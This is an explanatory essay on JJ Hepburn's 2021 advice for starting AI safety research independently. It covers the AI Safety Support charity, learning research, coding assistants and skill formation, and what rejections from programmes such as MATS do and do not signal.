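# JJ Hepburn's Advice on Starting AI Safety Work Independently

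## The 2021 post and the organisation behind it

JJ Hepburn published the short post "Getting started independently in AI Safety" on 6 July 2021 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion forum. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Hepburn wrote for people who wanted to do that research but had no mentor, no laboratory and little computing power. He co-founded AI Safety Support (AISS), a charity that helped newcomers to the field from 2020 until it closed in July 2023.

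The post takes about two minutes to read. It had 41 points (a tally of readers' votes) and 10 comments when last recorded on the forum's topic page for the charity, *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. Those figures put it near the middle of the ten posts listed there.

Hepburn claims that many would-be researchers spend too long on prerequisites, the mathematics, programming and machine learning that people tell them to learn first. He thinks they should start a project now, even one that interests nobody else. He compares spending six months on more study with spending six months on a project that fails. Neither gives the field anything new, but the person with the failed project has practised planning and research methods and will probably manage the next attempt better. He argues this from his own experience and cites no data.

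The post covers choosing a project and learning what the project demands, which is much narrower than the general guide to entering the field that its title suggests. Hepburn assumes the reader already has the time, so he gives no advice on funding it, and he does not discuss applying for jobs or courses. The main contact he offers is himself. The post ends with his email address, a link for booking a call and a line saying he is keen to talk to new people. He also points to a field guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, and to a list of study guides and research agendas. When a commenter suggested asking others in the community for project ideas, he agreed that this was great for anyone who could do it.

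### Ways into the field in mid-2021

A newcomer that summer had a few alternatives to working alone, including AI Safety Camp, which Hepburn and his co-founder, Linda Linsefors, had both helped to organise in earlier years. According to AI Safety Support's website, participants found collaborators around the world, settled on a research proposal, prepared online as a team and then tried the research during a nine-day retreat. Teams came up with their own projects and asked mentors to help. Remmelt, who spoke for the camp in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversation notes from late 2021, said that people often picked poor projects and that mentors often had little interest in them. For the next edition, the organisers had mentors propose the problems instead. Hepburn told the same interviewer that he thought the camp was good, but that nobody should read too much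 into how a participant performed there, since a capable person could land in a team whose project had no chance of succeeding.

AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run from Cambridge, was in its first rounds. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Participants read about why AI might be dangerous and about the main research agendas, then had four weeks for a project. Someone involved in running the course said in those interviews that the organisers had not designed it to teach machine learning or to get people jobs, and that projects were not its strength either.

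Several research groups took interns, but Linsefors warned in May 2021 that these places were usually very competitive. There were fewer of them than usual that summer. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford cancelled its summer research programme, according to *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the grants of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF, which has paid for independent AI safety research and for AI Safety Support, also gave $11,094 to a new Swiss summer programme so that it could take four more students, all of whom came from other programmes that had run out of room. Bergal thought it plausible that there were too few summer places for students who might become very strong researchers.

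The remaining route was a PhD. When someone asked about stepping-stone positions with lower educational requirements, Linsefors answered that a PhD is exactly that. She named the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a doctoral fellowship from the funder Open Philanthropy, and half a dozen other universities that seemed suitable. She added that there were still not many AI safety professors, though more and more universities had a few doctoral students or postdocs interested in the subject. Hepburn complained that this route was long, typically requiring an undergraduate degree, then a master's in machine learning, then the doctorate. Some employers would not consider an applicant without a doctorate.

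Each of these routes, with the partial exception of the reading course, required someone else to offer a place. A person could start the kind of project Hepburn recommended without applying to anyone, which is much of its appeal.

### What AI Safety Support offered

Hepburn and Linsefors began AI Safety Support as an initiative with a web page in May 2020 and registered it as an incorporated association in Australia that October. They announced it on the EA Forum on 19 November 2020. By then both had spent most of their working time on it for several months. They were asking for donations because they could not keep it going alongside separate jobs. AI Safety Support said its purpose was to provide "resources, networking opportunities and support" to early-career, independent and transitioning researchers.

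Most of the charity's activities were lightweight and online. It began holding discussion days in June 2020, and by November it held them twice a month, at hours chosen for different time zones. Each had a talk, an icebreaker and small-group conversation about research in progress. The charity also helped grow a Slack workspace that Andrei Alexandru had set up, with channels for finding study partners and for people applying to graduate school. It kept a public list of study guides, research agendas and other links.

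Mentor matching was more of an experiment. Anyone could ask for a mentor. As a rule of thumb, people could be mentors if they were in at least the third year of a PhD or had a few publications as independent researchers. The founders reasoned that people with that experience were already more senior than most in such a new field. Sign-ups for the first round closed on 30 November 2020, and mentoring was due to begin in January. In May 2021 Linsefors expected another round but had no date for it.

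By May 2021, Linsefors was sending people to a coach for their physical and mental health, and that December the charity advertised free health coaching sessions to anyone working on AI safety.

The service closest to Hepburn's post was the free career call. In the first months, callers spoke to Hepburn or Linsefors, who wrote that they did not have all the answers but could probably give a newcomer a better map of the career landscape. The charity later called this coaching. One of its staff said it was for undergraduates looking for research positions, software engineers and research scientists who wanted to move into the field, and independent researchers or community organisers thinking of applying for funding. Callers could also discuss a particular decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or which of two positions to take. The same staff member asked others to keep a low bar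 for referring people.

*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* records that Hepburn met about two new people a week on average, most of them early in their research careers. At that rate he would have met about a hundred in a year. He tried to work out who should talk to whom and introduced them, since people tend to put off approaching a stranger who may turn them down. He then followed up to hold them to their plans. He described his help as thinner and broader than a mentor's, and often useful because it came when someone needed it.

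The LTFF paid for some of this. Its July 2021 grants, made in the same month as the post, included $25,000 for six months of Hepburn's salary so that he could continue his one-to-one support. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wrote up that grant for Bergal and colleagues, noted that the charity had an "unclear future" and that the money was meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to the charity. Hubinger thought Hepburn was doing good work and would have been sorry to see him take a day job. Hubinger knew the field well, but he did not say how many people Hepburn had helped or what they did next.

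The charity does not appear to have published such figures either, so the remaining evidence is testimony. When Hepburn announced the closure, one person wrote that they had used the health coaching, the newsletter, the Slack workspace and the charity's help with handling grants, and had found them all very helpful. Another said the charity had mattered most to people without close connections to the field's inner circles, who could find a friendly person there willing to explain how things stood. People who comment on a farewell announcement are mostly grateful, so these comments show that some users valued the help, but not how many callers went on to do research or how many would have done so without a call.

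The charity's funding grew after 2021. It spent about $170,000 that year and planned to spend around $650,000 in 2022. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Future Fund and the LTFF's $25,000, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The charity had closed by the following July.

### What newcomers said they lacked

In early 2021 the charity surveyed people interested in AI safety about what was holding them back. Respondents in academia were much more likely than those in industry to want a reading list, an overview of the field, or ideas for projects and problems to work on. Industry respondents asked more often for jobs, internships and fellowships, and for ways to signal their ability to employers. They also worried more about funding.

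These groups are small. Thirty-eight respondents from industry and 27 from academia answered the question about what information they were missing, and 89 and 31 answered the one about what would help them. If about half of each group picked a given answer, chance alone could produce a gap between the groups of around 25 percentage points on the first question and 20 on the second. The respondents also chose to take part, and the line between industry and academia is blurry in this field. The survey is decent evidence of the range of things people wanted but weaker evidence of which group wanted what.

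Hepburn's post addresses the academics' list of wishes better than the industry list. It offers a method for finding a project idea, but very little for someone looking for a fellowship or a way to support themselves while changing careers.

Linsefors replied to the survey's wish list, first by email to the respondents and then in a forum post on 28 May 2021, about six weeks before Hepburn's. One respondent had asked for detailed lists of the qualifications employers wanted. Linsefors answered that no one knows exactly what a safety researcher needs to know, and that the most important factor in getting a research job is having one's own ideas and opinions about what research to do. She pointed out that even internships often require applicants to write a research proposal. She suggested learning enough to start asking questions, then learning whatever is needed to answer them.

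This is very near to Hepburn's advice, but it adds a reason he leaves out. He recommends a project mainly for what it teaches. Linsefors says it also prepares people for what employers ask, because someone who has worked on their own question has something to put in a proposal. She based this on her knowledge of the field. The survey did not test it, since it asked newcomers what they wanted and did not ask employers whom they hired.

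She was also blunter than Hepburn about the risks. She wrote that junior researchers generally do not get job security, and that anyone who wants financial security should take a well-paid career elsewhere and save. She added that research can turn out to be a dead end, and told people who would be unhappy with that not to do it.

### Who gives this advice in 2026

AI Safety Support no longer exists, so a reader who follows the post today needs someone else to call. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice, runs the largest service. It has spoken with over 8,000 people, according to its page *Talk through what's happening in AI*, and in one year it made more than 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. Each adviser has 10 to 12 conversations a week, according to *Open position*, its 2026 job advertisement. Hepburn's two new people a week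 are few by comparison, though he was also helping to run a charity.

80,000 Hours' advising service is more selective than Hepburn's was. Applicants fill in a form that takes about ten minutes and wait two to three weeks for a reply. An automated system reviews applications first, and its decision may stand without a human check if the organisation is highly confident that staff would agree. The advisers currently concentrate on people who could make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience, though they still speak to students. They are much more likely to accept people who have used the organisation's materials, according to its page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. Anyone can use its AI adviser without applying.

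80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it advised would recommend the service to a friend and that 76% changed their career plans to something with higher impact. This is more evidence of results than AI Safety Support left, but the people advised had been selected and were judging their own plans, and there is no comparison with similar people who did not have a call.

AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, is closer in spirit to what Hepburn did. It offers 30-minute "navigation calls" to people at any level of experience. In autumn 2025, it told prospective volunteers that its volunteer advisers are typically not experts in AI safety, but are confident about learning how the field fits together and finding resources for others. Callers can therefore expect help with where to look and whom to meet, but probably not an assessment of a research idea. The organisation also runs virtual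 office hours and "quest parties", where people form or join a team to study or work.

AISafety.com, a website that gathers resources for newcomers, keeps a list of free advisers. Bryce, who announced it on the EA Forum, said that many people who want to work on AI safety do not know that free advice calls exist, and credited a call with 80,000 Hours for much of his route into his job. The 16 March 2026 version, titled *Advisors*, has 19 active entries and three inactive ones. The active entries include Probably Good, which helps people compare career paths, and Successif, which advises experienced professionals moving into work on AI risk. The inactive entries include Arkose, which advised experienced machine learning researchers and engineers, and Nonlinear, which advised people thinking of founding an AI safety organisation.

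Most of the active advisers deal with careers. Two other entries may be more useful to someone already working on their own project. Effective Thesis supports students through a thesis, and an individual who goes by Gurkenglas advises on mathematics, code and alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

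## Choosing and carrying out a first project

Like most people who advise newcomers, Hepburn suggests starting with papers and forum posts from the field. But unlike most, he wants people to read with the intention of getting distracted, following any part of a paper that interests them even if the next item on the reading list has to wait. *AI safety starter pack*, a later guide that recommends his post, similarly suggests skimming the forum headlines, reading what sounds interesting, and coming back another time if nothing does.

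Hepburn tells readers to write down questions, apparent gaps, and points they find unclear or disagree with as they read papers. He advises against taking notes or summarising, because nobody will test readers on the papers and they can always open them again. Next, they should look up references and other resources that might answer their questions. If this leads to something more interesting, he tells them to keep going, within reason.

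A question that a search doesn't answer can become a first project. Hepburn suggests that clarifying a small part of someone else's publication is a good way to learn and also gives the community something useful, often as a forum post. A beginner who finds no answer may have missed an existing one, since experts often discuss a problem under a name that newcomers don't know. Missing it matters little if the aim is to learn, but it is worth searching again before publishing.

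Some questions stay at one line and the reader never returns to them, while others grow to a few sentences, or to a page with ideas for an answer and experiments to run. Hepburn expects that one of them will eventually be hard to stop thinking about, and he recommends making it the project. By then the main obstacle is probably worrying that nobody else would care. He says to do it anyway, because a project that interests you is much harder to find than one that interests everyone else.

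### A sample question list

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant helps them. They gave 52 people two short tasks in a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use the assistant, and everyone took a quiz straight afterwards without it. The people who had the assistant scored lower. The paper needs little mathematics, and it bears on AI safety because people who check AI-written code have to understand it. A reader following Hepburn's method might write:

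- **One line.** Would the gap still be there a week later?
- **A few sentences.** People who asked the assistant only about concepts did much better than people who had it write everything. Did asking about concepts help them, or were they better programmers to begin with? Everyone did a warm-up task without AI, so the warm-up times might give a hint.
- **A page, shortened here.** Would people learn more if they had to ask for an explanation of any code the assistant wrote? Assign people at random to no AI, free use of AI, or AI with that rule. Give the quiz twice, a week apart. Record screens, because in the first pilot 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

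The third entry would make a good study but a poor first project. By a standard sample-size calculation, it would need about 115 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Shen and Tamkin's. At the $150 they paid each participant, three groups would cost about $52,000. A beginner could instead spend a few days, and no money, working with the annotated session transcripts they published. The beginner could label each request, see who asked for explanations, and, if the files include warm-up times, check whether those people had been quicker at the warm-up.

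### Six months of study or six months on a project

Hepburn's comparison of six months of extra study with six months on a failed project depends on treating both as practice. Programming students write their own version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, without worrying whether anyone needs another one. He thinks people should judge a first research project the same way.

He also prefers just-in-time learning, or learning a technique when a project requires it rather than in advance. He had read machine learning papers and thought he understood them. Reading alone didn't show him that he was wrong, and he found out only when he needed their techniques for a project.

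His comparison leaves out how six months of study might affect the next project. Someone with a year could do two six-month projects, with chance *p* that the first produces something useful and chance *r* that the second does. Or they could study for six months and then do one project, with chance *s* that it produces something useful. The first plan yields *p* + *r* useful projects on average and the second yields *s*, so studying first is better only if *s* is greater than *p* + *r*.

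If *p* is 5% and *r* is 15%, study would have to raise the chance of success above 20%, which is fairly demanding. But if the person flounders and learns little from the failure, so that *p* is zero and *r* is only 8%, then study that brings *s* to 15% is clearly the better choice. These numbers are only illustrations, but Hepburn's argument does seem to depend heavily on how much people learn from a failed project, and they will probably learn much less if they cannot tell why it failed.

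### The objection that some people start too soon

One commenter agreed with the post but added that too many other people do not feel held back enough. The commenter gave the example of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Someone planning a project in this area might really benefit from first working through Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free course from OpenAI. The commenter asked how people can tell which group they are in.

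A reader posting as rory_greig thought just-in-time learning could cover this case, since someone could try the project, realise they were hopelessly out of their depth, and then take the course. But rory_greig added that this might be demoralising.

The commenter answered that a beginner who has heard that machine learning is an art of turning knobs until things work may mistake a broken setup for ordinary difficulty. Beginners may also not know which tools exist, such as a dashboard that plots training progress. Courses are at least meant to present these details in the right order. The commenter also mentioned software that silently clips rewards, which can make a beginner's careful reward design useless.

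Clipping to the range −1 to 1 means that the software replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. Suppose a beginner wants to know whether a bigger bonus for reaching a checkpoint changes what an agent learns. They train one agent with a bonus of 1 and another with a bonus of 5:

| Run | Reward from the environment | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small bonus | 1 | 1 |
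| Large bonus | 5 | 1 |

Both runs train the same agent, apart from random variation. The beginner may conclude that the size of the bonus does not matter, even though the experiment never varied it.

Clipping can also change which behaviour the agent learns. Suppose the agent can collect 1 point in two steps or 5 points in four, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Without clipping, the short route is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the long route 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28, so the agent should learn the long one. Clipping reduces the 5 points to 1, so the long route is worth only 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66 and the agent learns the short one. The training curve can show improvement either way, because the agent is getting better at collecting the reward it receives.

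Logging the reward as it leaves the environment and again just before the learning algorithm uses it produces the two columns in the table and reveals the problem. This takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to suspect that anything happens to the reward between those two points.

Hepburn replied that this was always tricky. He compared advice to medicine, some of which is safe for almost everyone in moderation, while some suits only certain people and needs a professional's recommendation. When unsure, he would aim for the harder option. He thought someone on the margin should start the deep reinforcement learning project and fall back on the course if the project quickly proved too hard.

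When another commenter asked about reimplementing existing papers, Hepburn said that was great too, and that anyone already learning a lot in some other way should ignore most of his advice.

These replies are sensible, but they don't answer the commenter's question. Falling back on the course helps only someone who notices that the project is too hard, and the person with the clipped rewards has results that look fine. The comparison with medicine has a similar gap, since a person working alone has nobody to write the prescription. Reimplementing a paper is his most useful suggestion here, because a beginner can check their results against the published ones.

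### Evidence from research on learning

Education researchers have studied a similar disagreement for decades. Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared students who tried problems before being taught with students who were taught first. Students who tried problems first did better on understanding and transfer to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average student in that group ahead of about 64% of those taught first. The order made no clear difference to how well students carried out procedures.

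This is some support for starting before you feel ready. But the students who tried problems first all received instruction afterwards, and the benefit was larger when teachers built that instruction on the students' own attempts. People following Hepburn's advice have to arrange that instruction themselves.

Teaching first worked slightly better, however, for general skills such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment. This result is less favorable to Hepburn's advice, because those skills are close to the research methods he hopes people will learn from a failed project.

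*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined 580 comparisons between explicit teaching and unassisted discovery, in which learners got no guidance or feedback during the task. The unassisted learners did 0.38 standard deviations worse. In another 360 comparisons, learners who worked things out with support did 0.30 standard deviations better than those taught in other ways. The support included feedback, worked examples and prompts to explain their reasoning.

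Working without correction seems more dangerous than starting early. Someone working alone can correct some of their own mistakes by attempting a problem, then comparing their attempt with the textbook section or the published code. Feedback from other people would help too.

This evidence all comes from a setting quite unlike independent research. About a third of Sinha and Kapur's comparisons involved undergraduates, and roughly half came from quasi-experiments in real classrooms, according to UT Austin's *Instruction Then Problem-Solving, or Vice Versa?*, a summary for university teachers. Most covered mathematics or physics, where a teacher already knew the answer, whereas a research project can last months and often nobody knows the answer. The effect sizes are therefore a reason to prefer some ways of working over others, but they don't estimate the effect of Hepburn's method.

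#### Questions or summaries

The evidence for writing questions is more limited. *Comparison of Self-Questioning, Summarizing, and Notetaking-Review as Strategies for Learning From Lectures* (King, 1992) studied 56 underprepared college students in three classes. All the students took notes on a lecture. One class then wrote and answered their own questions, another wrote summaries, and the third reviewed their notes.

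On an immediate test, the questioners scored 0.63 standard deviations higher than the note reviewers, and the summarisers scored 1.33 higher. A week later, the questioners' advantage over the note reviewers was 0.87 and the summarisers' was 0.57. Questioners and summarisers did not differ significantly on either test, so King's results support questions over rereading but give little reason to stop writing summaries.

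Her questioners had also been trained with prompts such as "What do you think would happen if...?", and they answered their own questions. A lighter version had much less effect. Olde Bekkink, Donders and colleagues (2015), in *Challenging students to formulate written questions*, randomly assigned groups of medical students to write one extra question each and choose the best two to discuss. These students averaged 7.2 out of 10 on the relevant part of the exam, compared with 6.9 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

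Hepburn has a point about summaries. *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* explains that earlier reviewers rated summarising as a low-utility technique because the benefit depends on the quality of the summary, and untrained learners often write poor ones. But these studies measured what students remembered or understood. None tested whether questions help someone find a project, which is Hepburn's main reason for wanting them. A reasonable compromise is to keep his question list, try to answer the questions, and write a short summary of the few papers that a project depends on.

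### How long to study first

Unlike Hepburn, Neel Nanda (2025) gives a timeline in weeks in *how to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand AI models by studying their internal workings, and Nanda mentors fellows in it at MATS, a selective AI safety research fellowship. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and continuing only with those that go well.

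This month is meant for people who already know basic Python and introductory machine learning. It includes writing a small language model from scratch and learning the field's main techniques by coding them. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code. He considers his field unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. Someone whose experiments take a week to run would probably need longer to learn as much.

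*AGI safety career advice* says that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start deep learning research in general, and that people can learn the rest as they go. It says coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. That fits the reward-clipping example, where the experiment would be worthless even if the beginner's mathematics were perfect.

Nanda agrees with Hepburn that a first project does not need to impress anyone. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was new or obvious, Nanda recommended not worrying about that at first and learning how to do anything at all. He told another reader, who was unsure which research area to choose, that they would probably learn more about whether they liked the work from a weekend project than from a lot of reading.

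Hepburn and Nanda disagree about how to choose a project. Hepburn suggests following curiosity until a question holds your interest. Nanda encourages people to practise this but warns that their curiosity will often mislead them at first. Choosing good problems is one of the slowest research skills to learn, so he tells beginners to "cheat" by extending an existing paper or taking a well-defined idea from someone else. His approach seems safer for a first project of a few days, since beginners can check their work against a known result. Hepburn's may matter more for a longer project, because people working alone have to rely on their own interest to keep going.

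### Working with coding agents

In 2021 a beginner who finished a programming project had almost certainly learned to program a little better. That is less certain now that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code, can do the work. They make it much easier to start, and an agent that reads the code may well notice the clipped rewards. But Hepburn argues that a failed project is worth the time because of what it teaches, and a person who leaves the work to an agent may not learn that even if the project fails.

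The trial in the sample question list is the most direct evidence. Shen and Tamkin gave participants 35 minutes for the tasks, with or without a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reported the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it.

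The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned. Within the AI group, results varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
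| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table cannot show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. The overall difference is stronger evidence because Shen and Tamkin assigned AI access at random. But the study covered only about an hour with one library, and most participants had at least four years of coding experience. The assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model, and worked only through chat. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they did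 not test this.

A finished project is also poor evidence of what its maker learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that competitive programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same work as those who use it to support practice, yet differ in skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and linked them to competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The pattern of who qualified was consistent with those competitions selecting people who had used AI to support their practice. People working alone can try a crude version of that test by closing the assistant and explaining, or rewriting, the code their result depends on.

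Nanda's advice on using language models depends on what the person is trying to learn. He thinks beginners should use them heavily to explain papers, set exercises and criticise their understanding. But when working through a coding tutorial or learning a new library, they should write the code themselves first and use the model as a tutor when stuck. For research code he considers AI help essential, though he recommends reimplementing key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the original code. He expected this part of his guide to become outdated quickly, and agents have improved a great deal since September 2025. His distinction between learning to code and writing research code still seems right for someone whose first project is mainly practice.

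### When to continue, narrow or pause

Hepburn does not say how to tell whether a project is going well. The best reason to continue is that the work keeps changing what you think. A negative result counts if you can say what it rules out and have checked for obvious bugs that could have produced it. It also helps if you still want to know the answer, since that was why you chose the question.

A project is too broad if its next useful result is months away or depends on money, data or computing power that you don't have. The $52,000 experiment is an example, and the transcripts are the narrower version. For small projects, Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and he thinks it is fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Someone on a longer project can allow more time, but should probably decide how much before starting. Nanda also recommends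 spending at least an hour at the end of each small project reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently.

Pausing to study makes sense when you can't say what the code should output if it worked, or can't reproduce a simple published result. It also makes sense when the same gap in your knowledge keeps stopping you, or when an agent keeps fixing errors you couldn't explain to someone else. Half a day on the missing topic is often enough. If each answer reveals several more things you don't understand, it is better to take the course first and return to the question list afterwards.

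## Getting feedback and applying for funding or places

People in an office or laboratory get a lot of feedback without asking for it, because colleagues comment over lunch on a half-finished idea or an odd graph. Independent researchers mostly lack this. Frances Lorenz described the problem in *Enabling more feedback*, which Hepburn posted on the EA Forum in December 2021. Independent researchers can share drafts, write posts or book video calls, but Lorenz thought these were intimidating and hard to arrange. In these exchanges, one person also tends to explain the work while the other comments, which leaves little room to explore an idea together.

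AI Safety Support proposed discussion events of about 90 minutes, perhaps with a break halfway so that people could leave without embarrassment. A host would briefly present some work and then discuss it freely with the group. If the same people kept coming, they would get to know each other and the conversation would improve. The charity would organise the events, so nobody would have to ask for a favour.

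The hosts of the first event found it encouraging. One participant was tired of reading and "hungry for discussions", while another could not attend regularly because it took too much time. The charity particularly wanted people who already knew the field, but Lorenz admitted it was hard to convince them the events were worth their time. That problem seems inherent to the idea, since experienced people have the most to offer but usually already have colleagues to talk to.

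### What a lone researcher can do

*How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* warns that nobody will read a newcomer's work by default, so publishing a draft may not be enough to get feedback. It advises showing people a minimal version of a research idea and then changing it, as founders do with products. For example, a newcomer might send one page to two people before writing ten pages.

An email to a paper's author works best when it asks something they can answer in a few minutes. Someone working on Shen and Tamkin's transcripts could ask whether the files include warm-up times, which is much easier to answer than a request for thoughts on a draft. At hackathons, where people usually build a small project over a weekend, teammates can react quickly to each other's ideas. A shared office comes closest to what Lorenz described, though many newcomers don't live near one.

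Peer review gives slower feedback. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, an independent researcher describes taking eight months to get a first AI security paper into a 2026 workshop. The researcher and one collaborator spent two weeks checking that the idea could work, about four months building and testing, and another four writing. Reviewers then told them that the contribution had value. Peer review is a better test than praise from friends, but it comes too late to fix a project that went wrong in the first week.

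People who get little feedback may also take it too seriously. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) partly because some people had given up after one rejection or one bad conversation at a conference. A commenter who mentored newcomers far from the main research hubs said that some of them had been discouraged most by relying on sparse text for contact with the field. Another said that junior people wildly overestimate how often senior people form lasting negative views of them.

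### How reviewers see an application

Hepburn published *The Application is not the Applicant* in January 2022. After a hiring round the year before, he and his colleagues had offered to talk to everyone who didn't reach the interview stage. Some of these people would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. He found that people undersold themselves in applications far more often than they exaggerated, though he had also met applicants who submitted strong applications and then disappointed in interviews.

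He explains this using the statistical terms precision, the share of accepted applicants who are suitable, and recall, the share of suitable applicants who are accepted. Reviewers have strong reasons to care about precision, because a bad hire or a wasted grant is visible and somebody has to answer for it. They have much less reason to care about recall, because they rarely find out what happened to the good applicants they rejected.

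Hepburn says that the number of applications an organisation receives almost always grows faster than its capacity to review them, so reviewers often look for reasons to reject, especially in the early stages. He tells applicants to assume that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy", knows only what is on the page and will not look anything up. He often rejected people because they had not answered a question well enough for him to judge them.

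Hepburn's main tip is to read guides written for reviewers and interviewers, because guides for applicants miss things that are obvious to the people assessing them. If a grant application says, "I plan to explore how AI affects learning," a reviewer cannot tell what the applicant will do. An application that says, "I will label every request in these published transcripts and need $1,500 for three weeks" is much easier to judge, even if the reviewer rejects it.

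Hepburn regards credentials as quick signals, since a reviewer can check for a doctorate in seconds, while judging someone's research takes hours. Chan considers grades, education and publication counts fairly weak indicators of research success, but also reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctorate are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application, which leaves them little else to judge by.

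A language model may now review applications. An analysis of selection at MATS (2026), dated 10 May, describes how a model screened all the applications for the fellowship's summer 2026 cohort, then used rubrics to score those that passed. The analysis has no named author or publisher, and MATS does not appear to have announced it, but it draws on internal records that an outsider would be unlikely to have.

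On the empirical track, which drew the most applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Directly relevant research experience got full weight, adjacent experience 85% and distant experience 60%. A strong researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score. Applicants whose earlier work is relevant in a way that isn't obvious should explain the connection.

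References from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type, which is another reason to contact researchers well before applying.

### How much to read into a rejection

Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, about the size of that MATS round. Assume that 300 of them are suitable and that 90% of the people who get in are suitable, though nobody knows the real figure for either. Then 108 suitable people get in and 192 do not, so precision is 90% but recall is only 36%.

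Before the decision, an applicant picked at random has a 300 in 2,200 chance of being suitable, or 13.6%. A rejection lowers the chance to 192 in 2,080, or 9.2%, so it is weak evidence that the applicant is unsuitable.

Even perfect reviewers would have to turn away 180 suitable people, because there are only 120 places. Reviewers' mistakes account for 12 of the 192 suitable people rejected. Hepburn is right that good applicants often get rejected, but in this example the shortage of places matters far more than reviewers' caution.

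The answer changes a lot with the assumed number of suitable applicants:

| Suitable applicants | Suitable but rejected | Rejected even with perfect selection | Chance of being suitable before the decision | Chance after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 42 | 30 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 192 | 180 | 13.6% | 9.2% |
| 600 | 492 | 480 | 27.3% | 23.7% |

If there are only slightly more suitable people than places, a rejection should worry the applicant more. These figures are also averages over everyone rejected, and it matters at which stage someone was rejected. In the real round, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of 2,203 applicants reached the final stage. Mentors' research groups ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers. The other 63 went on a waiting list. They got further than 91% of applicants, so they have little reason to conclude that they are unsuitable.

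#### Evidence on selection

The MATS analysis also compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. According to its summary, application features could explain at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings, but the figures in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* are 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the fit could be due to chance. A coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

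This is weaker evidence against applications than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in. A coding test may reliably screen out people who cannot program and still be useless for ranking the rest. The ratings are also rough, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others. The data fit the view that reviewers can spot many weak applications but struggle to rank the good ones.

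Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, had a similar experience with a fellowship that selected people by interview. After two years, the organisers had found no evidence that interview scores predicted how engaged fellows became, and they then admitted everyone they interviewed. However, engagement in a student group is very different from research ability, and here too the organisers could only track the people they had admitted.

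People who had applied to MATS before did better than first-timers in summer 2026. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors' groups ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Among those who reached the final stage on the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to fill in the form, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it gives no sign that an earlier rejection counts against anyone.

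A workshop organiser once told Chan that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute, and OpenAI later rejected Chan for internships twice without an interview. Chan went on to work at several AI safety organisations. Such stories show that people can still enter the field after early rejections, but those who left after similar setbacks are much less likely to tell theirs.

Funders sometimes reject applications for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. Astral Codex Ten is a blog that runs its own grant programme, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications. The organisers thought many of the rejected ideas were great, but lacked the money to fund them, had conflicts of interest or could not evaluate the work in enough depth.

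#### A grantmaker who looks past the application

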